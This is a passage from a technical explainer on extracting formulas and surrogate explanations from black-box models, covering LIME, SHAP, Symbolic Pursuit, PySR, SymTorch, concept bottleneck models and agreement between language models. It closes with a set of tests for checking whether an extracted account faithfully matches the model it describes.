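This is much like a regression table, but the slopes apply only near this wine and have no standard errors. Because the inputs run from 0 to 1, alcohol's slope of 0.313 means that going from the lowest to the highest alcohol content would raise the predicted score by 0.313 if the slope stayed constant. LIME also ranked alcohol, sulphates and pH highest, but gave more importance to the two measures of sulphur dioxide than the metamodel did.

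Expanding the formula around one case first gives a linear approximation, which LIME provides without a formula for the whole model. The advantage of the formula is that the expansion can continue. The next terms were 0.0623 times the square of one weighted sum and −0.0002 times the square of another, so nearly all the curvature, and therefore nearly all the interaction between inputs, came from the first of these.

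The NeurIPS reviewers of *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020) thought this was thin evidence of interpretability. One noted that no experiment compared the method with the 2019 version, and suggested using the breast-cancer task. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer raised the score but still considered the evidence insufficient to claim a practical improvement. Another objected to the method's original name, "Faithful Pursuit", because the paper hadn't defined "faithful" and the main improvement was in the length of the equations.

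### Comparing slopes with attributions

Crabbe and colleagues also report a test in which Symbolic Pursuit appears far better than LIME and SHAP. The black-box model was a linear function of three inputs:

f(x) = β1x1 + β2x2 + β3x3

They drew random positive coefficients and scaled them so that their squares added up to 1. They then used each method to compute the importance of the inputs at 30 random points and measured the squared difference from the coefficients. Over 100 repetitions, the average error was 0.02 for Symbolic Pursuit and 0.66 for both LIME and SHAP.

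The error for SHAP doesn't mean its attributions were wrong. For a linear model, the correct attribution is the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, as shown earlier. Here each input is uniform between 0 and 1, so the attribution of input i is βi × (xi − ½). The coefficients are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 at every point, but the correct attributions at (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) are 0, 0.27 and −0.13.

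If the test scales each set of attributions to length 1, as it does the coefficients, we can predict the error of perfectly accurate SHAP values. The squared distance between the scaled attributions and coefficients is 2 minus twice their dot product. Replacing every xi by 1 − xi, which is just as likely, changes the sign of all the attributions and therefore of the dot product. The dot product thus averages 0, and the squared distance averages 2, or 0.67 for each of the three inputs, close to the reported 0.66.

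LIME's result probably has a similar cause. A LIME surrogate fitted to the original numerical inputs would recover the slopes of a linear model almost exactly, as it did for x2 in the worked function. But by default, LIME's software for tabular data sorts each input into ranges and reports the effect of being in the current range. For an input with a positive slope, that effect is negative when the input's value is low. The test shows that Symbolic Pursuit can find the slopes of a linear function with three inputs, though an ordinary regression on the same queries would find them with no error.

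### Simpler building blocks

Abroshan and colleagues gave up G-functions because gradient descent almost never ends at parameter values for which the G-function reduces to a familiar function. For example, Symbolic Pursuit fitted exp(−3x1 + x2) with an R² of 0.96, but the result was a G-function with five fitted parameters and no closed-form expression.

Their method instead uses five adjustable families of functions: cubic polynomials, exponentials, sines, logarithms and a simple type of fraction. It arranges them in a three-layer tree with the inputs at the bottom. Each middle node adds up functions of some of the inputs, and the top node adds up functions of the middle nodes. This restores the outer functions that the 2019 software leaves out. For positive inputs, one middle node is enough to produce x1² × x2, as exp(2 log x1 + log x2).

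The fitting combines an evolutionary search with gradient descent:

1. Create 20 random trees.
2. Improve the numbers in each tree by gradient descent.
3. Compare each tree's output with the black-box model's, and keep the best few trees. A penalty on the number of connections can favour simpler trees.
4. Produce new trees by exchanging nodes between the survivors, changing the family of a function, or deleting a connection.
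5. Repeat until a tree fits well enough or the time runs out.

The method scored highest on three of the four two-input functions, with R² values of 0.996, 0.895 and 0.952. On sin(x1 × x2) it reached 0.962, slightly less than Symbolic Pursuit and ordinary symbolic regression. Its expression for exp(−3x1 + x2) was

0.854 exp(−2.438 sin(1.371x1 − 0.0318) + 0.684x2 ÷ (0.016x2² + 0.204x2 + 0.426))

Abroshan and colleagues count this as identifying the correct form because the outer function is an exponential, but the expression inside it is wrong. In the true function, raising x1 lowers the exponent at a constant rate of 3. In the extracted function, the rate falls from about 3.3 at x1 = 0 to about 0.8 at x1 = 1, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the effect of x1 weakens at high values, and the R² of 0.996 would not reveal the error.

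On real data, the two methods performed similarly. For a network trained on the yacht data, the fidelity was 0.993 for Abroshan and colleagues' method and 0.978 for Symbolic Pursuit. For the building-energy network, it was 0.970 and 0.996. Abroshan and colleagues' method was faster, taking 45 minutes on a personal computer for the yacht network, while Symbolic Pursuit took 215. Evaluating one G-function takes one to four seconds, and fitting requires many evaluations.

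Abroshan and colleagues also found that Symbolic Pursuit's results depend heavily on the random seed, the number that determines its random starting values. For an exponential function of four inputs, its R² was −0.008 with the software's default seed and 0.649 with another. They reported the better figure. Their own method reached 0.979, though it did worse than Symbolic Pursuit on ratios of polynomials with four to eight inputs.

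They acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantees, requires the analyst to choose many settings, and can't handle as many inputs as an image has pixels. The fit also depends on the choice of families. When they replaced their five families with a set that had no sine, the R² for sin(x1 × x2) fell from 0.962 to 0.840. The analyst therefore has to guess which functions the black-box model might have learned, and G-functions were meant to avoid that guess.

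## Searching for an equation with symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches over expressions built from the operators, inputs and constants that the analyst allows, without the fixed template of a G-function metamodel. Most users fit it to measured outcomes, but it can also produce a surrogate.

### How the search works

The program stores each expression as a tree in which every operator, input and constant is a node. In the tree for 2 × (x1 × x1 − 1) + x2, the plus sign is at the top, with x2 on one branch and the product on the other. An expression's length is its number of nodes, which is nine here.

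Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe how the search works in PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer:

1. Start with several separate populations of expressions.
2. Pick a few expressions at random from one population, usually two, and compare their fitness, which combines accuracy and length. The fitter one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and alter the copy by changing, adding or removing a node, or by exchanging branches with another expression. Fitter copies are more likely to survive.
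4. After many such contests, simplify the expressions (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tune their constants.
5. Move some expressions between populations, and repeat.

Throughout the search, the program keeps a record of the most accurate expression it has found at each length.

The search has to be selective because the number of candidates grows very quickly. With the operators +, − and ×, two inputs and adjustable constants, there are 275,562 possible nine-node trees, though many are equivalent. With 20 inputs, there are about 4.6 billion.

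### Choosing from the accuracy-length curve

The record of the best expression at each length is the accuracy-length curve, which researchers also call a Pareto front. For the worked function, with the same three operators, a perfect search would produce this curve:

| Nodes | Best expression | Average squared gap | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2 | 8 | 0.11 | |
| 3 | x1 × x1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
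| 5 | x1 × x1 − 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 2 × (x1 × x1 − 1) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 2 × (x1 × x1 − 1) + x2 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |

The less important input, x2, comes first because a single node can express a straight line but not a parabola. The order in which inputs enter the curve therefore doesn't show how important they are.

PySR chooses the row with the highest score:

score = ln(previous gap ÷ new gap) ÷ (number of nodes added)

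The last step raises fidelity only from 0.89 to 1, but it removes the remaining gap, so the exact formula easily gets the highest score. A real network would only approximate the function. If the network's average squared error were 0.01, the gap would fall from 1.01 to 0.01 at nine nodes, and the exact formula would score about 2.3, still by far the highest.

Expressions longer than nine nodes would begin to describe the network's errors, and the score would normally reject them because each extra node brings the expression only slightly closer to the network's output. Rejecting them suits a scientist who wants the law behind the data, but an auditor who cares about the errors should also look at the longer expressions.

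### Force laws from graph networks

In 2020, symbolic regression on its own could not handle problems with many inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, got around this by training a neural network whose parts were simple enough to search separately. They simulated groups of four or eight particles that attract, repel or pull on each other like springs, and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. The network works in three steps:

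1. For each pair of particles, a message function computes a list of numbers, the message, from the properties of both particles.
2. For each particle, the model adds up the messages from all the others.
3. A node function turns the particle's own properties and the summed message into an acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages, but training doesn't require the messages to be forces. Messages of 100 numbers bore almost no relation to the forces. For springs in two dimensions, the true force accounted for about 3% of the variance in the two most active numbers. Limiting each message to two numbers raised this to 100%, as did keeping all 100 but penalising their size, which pushes most of them towards zero. The penalty failed for electric charges, where the true force accounted for less than 1% of the variance, compared with 95% for two-number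 messages.

The restriction works because forces on a particle add up, and so do messages. The node function must therefore give the same result whether it converts each message separately or converts their sum, which makes it linear in the message. If messages and forces have the same number of components, the conversion can be reversed, so the messages must be the forces, perhaps rotated or stretched. If messages have 100 components, the conversion can't be reversed, and the network can spread a force over them in countless ways.

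Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the inputs and outputs of the message function. For the springs it returned

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy) ÷ r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the straight-line distance. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) × (1 − 1/r), the law for a spring of natural length 1, measured along one slanted direction. They also recovered a force that acts only when particles are more than 2 units apart. Other attempts failed, especially with networks that hadn't learned compact messages.

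Several design choices made the extraction possible. Having separate functions shrinks the search. If each of two functions has a billion candidates, searching for both together means considering 10^18 combinations, while searching for them separately means considering two billion candidates. The restricted message gives the search a recognisable target. The team also supplied Δx, Δy and r, so the search didn't have to find them. The network's structure and the restriction have to be in place before training, so this method can't explain a model that a lender or hospital already uses.

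### A dark-matter formula

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem to which nobody knew the answer. A simulation of the universe contained 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, and the network had to predict how dense each halo was relative to its surroundings. After training with the size penalty, each message contained only one informative number. The extracted formula for the excess density δ was

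δ = C1 + e ÷ (C2 + C3 × M), with e = Σ (C4 + Mj) ÷ (C5 + (C6 × dj)^C7)

M is the halo's mass, Mj is the mass of a neighbour and dj is the distance to that neighbour. The C's are constants, which the team refitted to the simulation data after extracting the formula. The extracted formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand, though the extracted formula has seven adjustable constants and the hand-designed one has three.

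To test the method on new data, they withheld the densest 20% of halos, trained another network on the rest and extracted a formula again. The new formula had the same form as before.

| | Average error, training halos | Average error, withheld halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar halos but much more accurate on the dense ones. This is an excellent result for a cosmologist, but the formula fails as a description of the network. Their average errors on the withheld halos differ by 0.053, so their predictions must differ by at least that much on average. Someone who used the formula to predict how the network handles dense halos would miss the network's mistakes.

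### Replacing parts of a network with SymTorch

Tan and colleagues turned this procedure into SymTorch, a general tool for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The user selects any part of a network that turns one list of numbers into another, whether a single layer or the whole model. SymTorch records the part's inputs and outputs on sample data, runs PySR separately for each output, and replaces the part with the chosen expressions. The rest of the network can then continue training with the equations in place.

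They first repeated the particle experiments with four forces, extracting two message components for each. When messages had two numbers from the start, or when the software pruned the least active numbers during training, all eight expressions had roughly the right form. With 100-number messages, only four of the eight did, although that network predicted accelerations about as well. An analyst therefore can't tell from a network's accuracy whether symbolic regression can extract a law from it.

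Part of the accuracy-length curve for an inverse-square force shows how close the choice of expression can be. The scores follow from the published losses:

| Length | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The expression of length 18 has the correct form. The one of length 16 is similar but gives Δx and Δy equal weight, and it scored only 0.01 worse.

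Some of the extracted laws leave out the mass of the particle that the force acts on. In these networks, the message function had learned accelerations instead of forces, so the node function only had to pass on their sum. The predictions are the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires an expression for one of the functions inside the network.

In a second set of experiments, Tan and colleagues trained networks on ten data points each, with an extra penalty for violating a known differential equation. They extracted sin(3.144x) × exp(−1.981t) from a network for heat flow, very close to the exact solution, sin(πx) × exp(−1.974t). For a damped oscillator, they recovered the damping exactly and the frequency to within 1.5%, but missed a small shift in timing. The training penalty already contained the governing equations, so they were finding solutions to known laws rather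 than discovering new ones.

The third test used the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion in three variables. The team mixed the three variables into ten observed ones and trained a network to compress them back to three and predict their rates of change. The extracted equations traced out the same two-lobed shape as the Lorenz equations, but differed from them because the network had learned different coordinates. On later data from the training trajectory, replacing the network's middle part with equations raised the squared error from 8.2 to 15.7. Further training of the surrounding layers reduced it to 12.7. All three errors are tiny compared with the variance of 8,631. Across 200 new trajectories, both versions with equations predicted much better than the original network, as the formula for dark matter had done.

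### Arithmetic and layers in language models

SymTorch can also treat a whole language model as a black box. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to add, multiply, count and convert temperatures, and fitted expressions to its answers. For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the accuracy-length curve, but the score preferred a longer one. For multiplication it chose

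x1 × (x0 + 1 ÷ (1.66 − 31.3 sin(x0)))

Tan and colleagues attribute the extra terms to systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. But errors in multiplying whole numbers are unlikely to follow the sine of one of those numbers. The extra term is large only where sin(x0) is near 0.053, so it may just fit a few wildly wrong answers.

In the most ambitious test, they replaced layers inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward layer, which takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. This is far too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They did this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixtures of the original numbers that vary most. They then replaced each layer with eight equations.

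They measured accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next words. The original model scored 10.79, making it roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 11 equally likely options. In the control condition, they skipped the same layers.

| Layers replaced | Rise in perplexity, equations | Rise in perplexity, skipping | Gain in speed, equations | Gain in speed, skipping |
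|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 30.5% |

Replacing a layer with equations also saves about 158 MB of memory, as much as skipping it. For a single layer, the equations avoid only about a fifth of the damage caused by skipping it. Most of the loss comes from the compression, since running the original layer on the compressed numbers raised perplexity by 0.45, almost exactly as much as the equations did. These results depend on replacing the least damaging layers first. Replacing only the network's second layer with equations raised perplexity by nearly 2,000.

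Tan and colleagues claim that no other open model of similar size beats the trade-off between speed and perplexity of their versions with one to seven replaced layers. Their measurements support this for up to four layers. With five, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. With six or seven, TinyLlama-1.1B is faster and has lower perplexity.

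The equations do little to explain the language model. Their inputs are mixtures of 1,536 internal numbers, and nobody knows what the mixtures mean.

### The decision rule of a classifier

The output of a classifier is a probability, which may have no short formula even when the decision depends on a simple quantity. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes the output as

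F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x)))

Here g is the simple quantity, φ is a complicated curve that the network applies to it, and the sigmoid maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. An expression fitted to the output would have to reproduce both g and φ.

Wetzel's method uses slopes to remove φ. It strips off the sigmoid, calculates the slope with respect to each input, and scales the list of slopes to length 1. By the chain rule, the slopes of φ(g(x)) are the slopes of g multiplied by a common factor, which the scaling cancels. Symbolic regression then searches for an expression whose scaled slopes match the network's.

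Suppose a classifier's decision depends on the worked function. At x1 = 1 its slopes are 4 and 1, which scale to 0.97 and 0.24. The expressions 2x1² + x2 and exp(2x1² + x2) give the same scaled slopes everywhere, so the method can't distinguish them from the worked function. It recovers g only up to a monotone transformation, which may change the values of g but keeps their order.

This is enough to show which cases the classifier treats alike and how the inputs trade off. At x1 = 1, for example, a small rise in x1 cancels a fall in x2 four times as large. A user can complete the rule by querying the classifier to find the value of g at which the decision changes. But unlike a coefficient, g alone doesn't show how far the probability moves when x1 rises by one unit.

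The method needs a smooth model whose slopes the analyst can calculate, which rules out boosted trees. Wetzel argues that copying only a network's outputs doesn't guarantee finding the features it uses. Matching the network's slopes doesn't reveal its internal steps, and Wetzel classes the method as an interpretation of function, not mechanism.

### Networks built for conversion

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which date from 2024, are designed to be converted into formulas. Each connection has an adjustable curve of one variable instead of a weight, and each node only adds its inputs. After training, the user can plot each curve, remove connections whose curves are nearly flat, and replace the others with familiar functions such as a square or a sine.

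One layer is enough for the worked function. The curve for x1 would be a parabola, the curve for x2 a straight line, and the output node would add them. A product such as x1 × x2 takes a second layer, because the network has to build it from squares of sums. In a larger network, the curves in later layers act on sums of earlier curves, so the complete formula can be too deeply nested to read even if each curve has a familiar name.

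A user who already has a black-box model could also train one of these networks as a surrogate for it.

### An accurate formula that is hard to read

Short expressions can be unreadable too. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, compared seven methods on 13 known functions, using ten datasets for each. One of the functions was

x1⁴ ÷ (x1⁴ + 1) + x2⁴ ÷ (x2⁴ + 1)

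Each term is 0 when its input is 0 and levels off at 1 as the input moves away from 0 in either direction. On one dataset, PySR returned

2.036 cosh(tanh(x1)) + 3.34 cosh(tanh(tanh(x2 × tanh(x2)))) − 5.5

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve and cosh is a U-shaped one. Over the range of the data, this formula has an R² of about 0.99 against the true function. But few readers could picture its shape, and those who tried would probably conclude that the two inputs affect the output differently, although their effects are identical.

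None of PySR's ten formulas for this function had the correct form. Their average squared error on inputs outside the training range was only 0.0003, but the test was easy because the true function is almost constant there. The choice of operators also contributed to the problem. Every program could use tanh and cosh, and another of the 13 functions contains tanh. Leaving both operators out for this function would have ruled out this formula.

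Morales and Sheppard's method, SeTGAP, starts from a trained neural network and analyzes one input at a time. It varies that input while holding the others at several sets of values. A second network, trained on a million artificial formulas, then generates a form that can fit all the resulting curves. SeTGAP combines the forms, adding one input at a time, and fits the constants to the original data. It found the correct form in all 130 runs, compared with 57 for PySR, which worked directly from the data.

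SeTGAP was also the slowest method in the comparison. Its second network was trained on formulas with at most seven operators, and it failed on an eight-operator function from another benchmark. Morales and Sheppard expect the merging step to become infeasible as the number of inputs grows.

### Why physics suits the method better than clinical or social data

Most of the successes above come from physics, where there are few relevant inputs and researchers know what they are. For example, the force between two particles depends on their positions and one or two other properties. But a hospital may have hundreds of measurements for each patient. Compressing them, as Tan and colleagues did with the language model, produces inputs that are hard to interpret.

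Units also narrow the search in physics, because a valid law can't add a mass to a distance. Morales and Sheppard report that almost every program in a large benchmark failed to find a formula for gravitational force, partly because the data covered only a narrow range of positions. The one that succeeded, AI Feynman, used the units of the variables. Questionnaire scores and yes-or-no answers have no physical units to narrow the search, and many clinical measurements also vary over a narrow range.

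Physical systems often follow a short law. When a model has learned one, the gap between equation and model falls sharply once the equation is long enough to express the law, then stops falling, as it did for the inverse-square force. A patient's risk or a person's income probably depends on many small influences, some of them unrecorded. Each added term may then improve the fit slightly, so no length stands out.

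Tan and colleagues' tests on ordinary datasets fit this picture. They used SLIME, a variant of LIME that fits a symbolic expression near one case instead of a straight line. For a network that classifies people in census data by income, with 108 inputs, the expression for one person's probability was

1 ÷ (x24 + (x33 + x25)(x38 + 32.90(x48 + x47 − 1.03(x24 + x49)(x11 + x61))) + 1.06)

For Californian house prices, SLIME was far more accurate than LIME, but in three of the five neighbourhoods tested, its expression fitted the network worse than a constant would have.

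Even when a short physical law describes the data, a model may not have learned it. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on planetary motion. The transformers predicted orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of them Newton's.

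## Testing whether the extracted account matches the model

Anyone who can query a model can test an account of it. The tests need no new outcome data, because the model's own outputs are the correct answers, and the analyst can query it on ordinary cases, rare cases and cases that have never occurred. The table lists six tests in the order to run them. The first two are quick to run and rule out many poor surrogates. The later ones are closer to how people use a coefficient or an equation.

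| Test | How to run it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New cases | Compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's on cases that played no part in the fit | Fidelity is much lower than on the fitting cases |
| 2. Straight line | Fit a linear regression to the same model outputs | The line does about as well |
| 3. Groups and unfamiliar inputs | Recalculate fidelity for each group and outside the training range | One group's predictions are all too low, or the gap widens at the edge of the data |
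| 4. Slopes | Raise each input by a realistic step in both surrogate and model | The outputs agree, but the changes differ in size or sign |
| 5. Reruns | Repeat the extraction with new random seeds, new queries and a retrained model | Equally good fits give different directions |
| 6. Direct queries | Check the particular changes that a reader will act on | The surrogate predicts a change that the model doesn't make |

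### New cases and a straight line

The new cases should come from the population where people will use the account, because fidelity depends on how much each input varies there. If x1 had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, the fidelity of the surrogate 2(x1² − 1) to the worked function would fall from 0.89 to 0.06, because x2 would cause nearly all the variation in the output. The analyst should also report the gap between the account and the model in the units of the prediction. A fidelity of 0.99 still leaves a typical gap of a tenth of the outputs' standard deviation, which is one percentage point if predicted risks have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

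A surrogate for the neighbourhood of one case, such as LIME's, needs a local version of fidelity. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give this one:

local R² = 1 − Σ wi × (f(xi) − g(xi))² ÷ Σ wi × (f(xi) − f̄)²

Here f is the model, g is the surrogate, f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs, and the weight wi falls with distance from the case. At x1 = 1 in the worked function, where the true slope is 4, LIME's coefficients of 3.98, 2.67 and 0.73 have local R² values of 0.998, 0.75 and 0.19, respectively. An R² of 0.19 is a clear warning, but many analysts would accept 0.75, even though the corresponding coefficient is a third too low. Yao and colleagues also recommend reporting how the analyst defined the neighbourhood and the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit.

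For the second test, the analyst fits an ordinary linear regression to the same model outputs and calculates its fidelity on the same new cases. In the φ-table experiments, a formula with a fidelity of 0.99 would have improved very little on the regression for the power-plant model, where the regression already reached 0.98, but a great deal for the bicycle-rental model, where it reached only 0.40.

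If the line does as well as the formula, the analyst should report the line, which is easier to read. If the line does better, the search for a formula has probably failed, because most methods could have returned a line.

### Random concepts as a comparison

Sometimes the best test of an extracted account is to compare it with a deliberately meaningless one. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model starts from a trained image network, which represents each picture as hundreds or thousands of numbers whose meanings nobody can name. The analyst keeps the network fixed and trains a small map from these numbers to scores for concepts such as "striped" or "yellow belly". A simple classifier then predicts the category from the concept scores alone. The analyst can read its weights as a table of coefficients, with the concepts as inputs.

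The table is useful only if the "striped" score measures stripes. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned concepts with random mixtures of the network's internal numbers. As they added mixtures, accuracy on images from 100 categories approached that of the original network. Published concept methods were only slightly more accurate than the same number of random mixtures. With enough mixtures, the classifier can in effect recover the network's internal numbers, whatever the mixtures are called.

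Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept map faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images of the task. They identify two things that can prevent this:

- The concept examples come from different kinds of images than the task does. A map that learned "striped" from abstract patterns may not recognise a striped square.
- A vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, supplies the concept labels and makes systematic errors. Random errors cancel out in training, but a labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects the texture of water teaches the map to do the same.

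The test used artificial images of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, where the true concepts are available. Of the two classifiers that used the concept scores, one learned from them and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into the 36 categories. CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO supplied the labels in the last three rows.

| Source of concept labels | Accuracy of concept scores | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
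|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, unrelated images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row because it adapts to whatever information the scores contain. The correct rule works only if the scores measure what they are named for.

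The last row also shows that two reasonable measures can conflict. Grounding DINO led to the most accurate concept scores of the three labellers but the worst results with the correct rule. Most concepts are presumably absent from any one image, so a map that rarely detects a concept is usually right. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's internal numbers. Grounding DINO ranks best by this measure, with the lowest correlation at 0.142 against 0.152 and 0.155. The size of the errors also matters, so the correlation alone is a poor basis for choosing a labeller.

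Their check for the first problem is more useful in practice. The analyst trains a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images. If the classifier can do this easily, the concept scores will probably be wrong on the task. The check needs no concept labels for the task, and its result had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors across the four image sets in the experiment. It should also work for the query points of an ordinary surrogate. If a simple classifier can tell those points from real patients, high fidelity on them is weak evidence of fidelity on real patients.

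### Groups and unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate's average fidelity can be high even when it fails completely in a small group. Suppose a model returns the worked function for 95% of people and that function plus 3 for the other 5%. A surrogate that returns the worked function for everyone has a fidelity of 0.95. Within the small group its fidelity is 0, because every prediction is too low by 3, which is one standard deviation.

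Low fidelity within a group can also be harmless, because fidelity depends on how much the outputs vary. An average squared gap of 0.1 gives a fidelity of 0.99 if the outputs have a variance of 9, but 0.80 if they have a variance of 0.5. The analyst should therefore compare both the gaps and the fidelities between groups.

Cases outside the training range matter if the population may change or if people will use the equation for extreme cases. Suppose that a search on the worked function returned

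16(1 − cos(x1/2)) − 2 + x2

The extracted cosine formula has a fidelity of 0.98 because a cosine curve is close to a parabola near its turning point. But at x1 = 4 and x2 = 0, the formula gives 20.7 and the model returns 30. Further out, the model's output keeps rising, but the cosine turns down again. A few queries at extreme values are enough to reveal the mismatch.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem with simplified transformers. They trained transformers on sequences of matching brackets and on computer code, then simplified the networks' internal representations by keeping only a few dimensions or by grouping similar values together. Researchers often do this to make a network easier to study.

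The simplified versions matched the originals closely on data like the training data, but less closely on new kinds of data, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. In some cases the original handled the new data and the simplified version failed, so someone who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original. In others the simplified version did better, and the same person would have overestimated the original.

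### Slopes that high fidelity doesn't secure

Suppose that a model has one input, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and returns

x + 0.01 sin(200x)

The surrogate is x. The average squared gap is about 0.00005 and the variance of the outputs is about 0.083, so the fidelity is about 0.9994. The surrogate's coefficient is 1 everywhere, but the model's slope is 1 + 2cos(200x), which runs from −1 to 3. Over about a third of the range, the model's output falls as x rises.

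Even higher fidelity wouldn't rule this out. With x + 0.001 sin(20,000x), the fidelity is 0.999994 and the slope runs from −19 to 21.

Whether the difference matters depends on how large a change in the input the reader cares about. If the surrogate's and the model's outputs never differ by more than ε, then the changes in their outputs between any two inputs differ by at most 2ε. When x rises by 0.1, the surrogate's output rises by 0.1 and the model's rises by between 0.089 and 0.111, so the coefficient is a good guide. When x rises by only 0.01, the model's output may fall by 0.007 or rise by 0.027.

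High fidelity is more informative about slopes if the model can't bend sharply. Suppose the gap between the model and the extracted account never exceeds ε, and the slope of that gap never changes faster than K per unit of x. Away from the ends of the range, the slopes of the model and the account then differ by at most √(2εK). For ε = 0.01 and K = 1, this limit is 0.14. In the example, K is 400, so the limit is 2.8, and the actual difference reaches 2. Someone who can only query the model doesn't know K, and no such limit exists for decision trees because their outputs jump.

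The fourth test therefore directly compares changes in the outputs of the surrogate and the model. For a few hundred new cases, the analyst raises one input by a realistic step in both, then reports how often the two changes in output have the same sign and how far apart they are. The surrogate 2(x1² − 1) passes this test for x1 but fails it for x2.

### Language models that agree on the answer

This problem is larger when researchers study an open language model, whose weights anyone can download, to learn about a closed one, because nobody fitted the open model to the closed model's outputs. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how well this substitution works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

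Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. For every pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds (prediction agreement) and between their changes in log-odds (attribution agreement).

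Median agreement was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution agreement to 0.17. Across seven test settings, prediction agreement was higher than attribution agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons. Measurement noise can't explain the low attribution agreement, because repeated measurements gave a ceiling of at least 0.91.

Splitting the questions by their correct answers makes it less clear that the models agree on the answers but disagree on the reasons.

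| Questions compared | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "Yes", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "No", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Much of the overall prediction agreement came from both models separating the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. Within each group, their confidence levels matched much less closely. The last two rows probably exaggerate the reversal, because selecting only questions that both models got right narrows the range of predictions, which tends to lower the correlation.

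Ordinary fidelity has the same weakness. Suppose that half of a model's outputs lie around 0 and half around 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each half. A surrogate that returns 0 for the first half and 10 for the second has a fidelity of 0.96 but describes none of the variation within either half. Squared correlation, unlike fidelity, also ignores scale and sign, so attributions with every sign reversed would have a squared correlation of 1 with the originals.

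Average agreement also hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o, a closed one. For the one-third of prompts where a single sentence gave Qwen's answer the strongest support, Qwen identified the correct sentence 82% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. For the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. An analyst could therefore rely on the open model only where one sentence clearly dominates.

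Internal similarity was no better a guide than matching predictions. The open models' attention patterns, which show how strongly the network draws on each part of the text, had a median agreement of 0.90, but attention in one model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's response to deletions. Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a substitute for the specific claim being made, so a claim about which sentences matter requires a test of attributions.

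Chlenski and colleagues excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't get log-probabilities from them, so the study can't answer the question for all current models.

### Reruns and direct queries

Three kinds of rerun can reveal different problems. Changing only the random seed, which greatly altered some of Symbolic Pursuit's results, shows whether the search is reliable. Drawing new query points shows whether the account depends on which cases the analyst chose. Retraining the model shows whether the account describes a pattern that persists across retrained models or only one of several models that predict equally well. If the account changes only after retraining, it may still be correct about each model, and an auditor of one model can use it.

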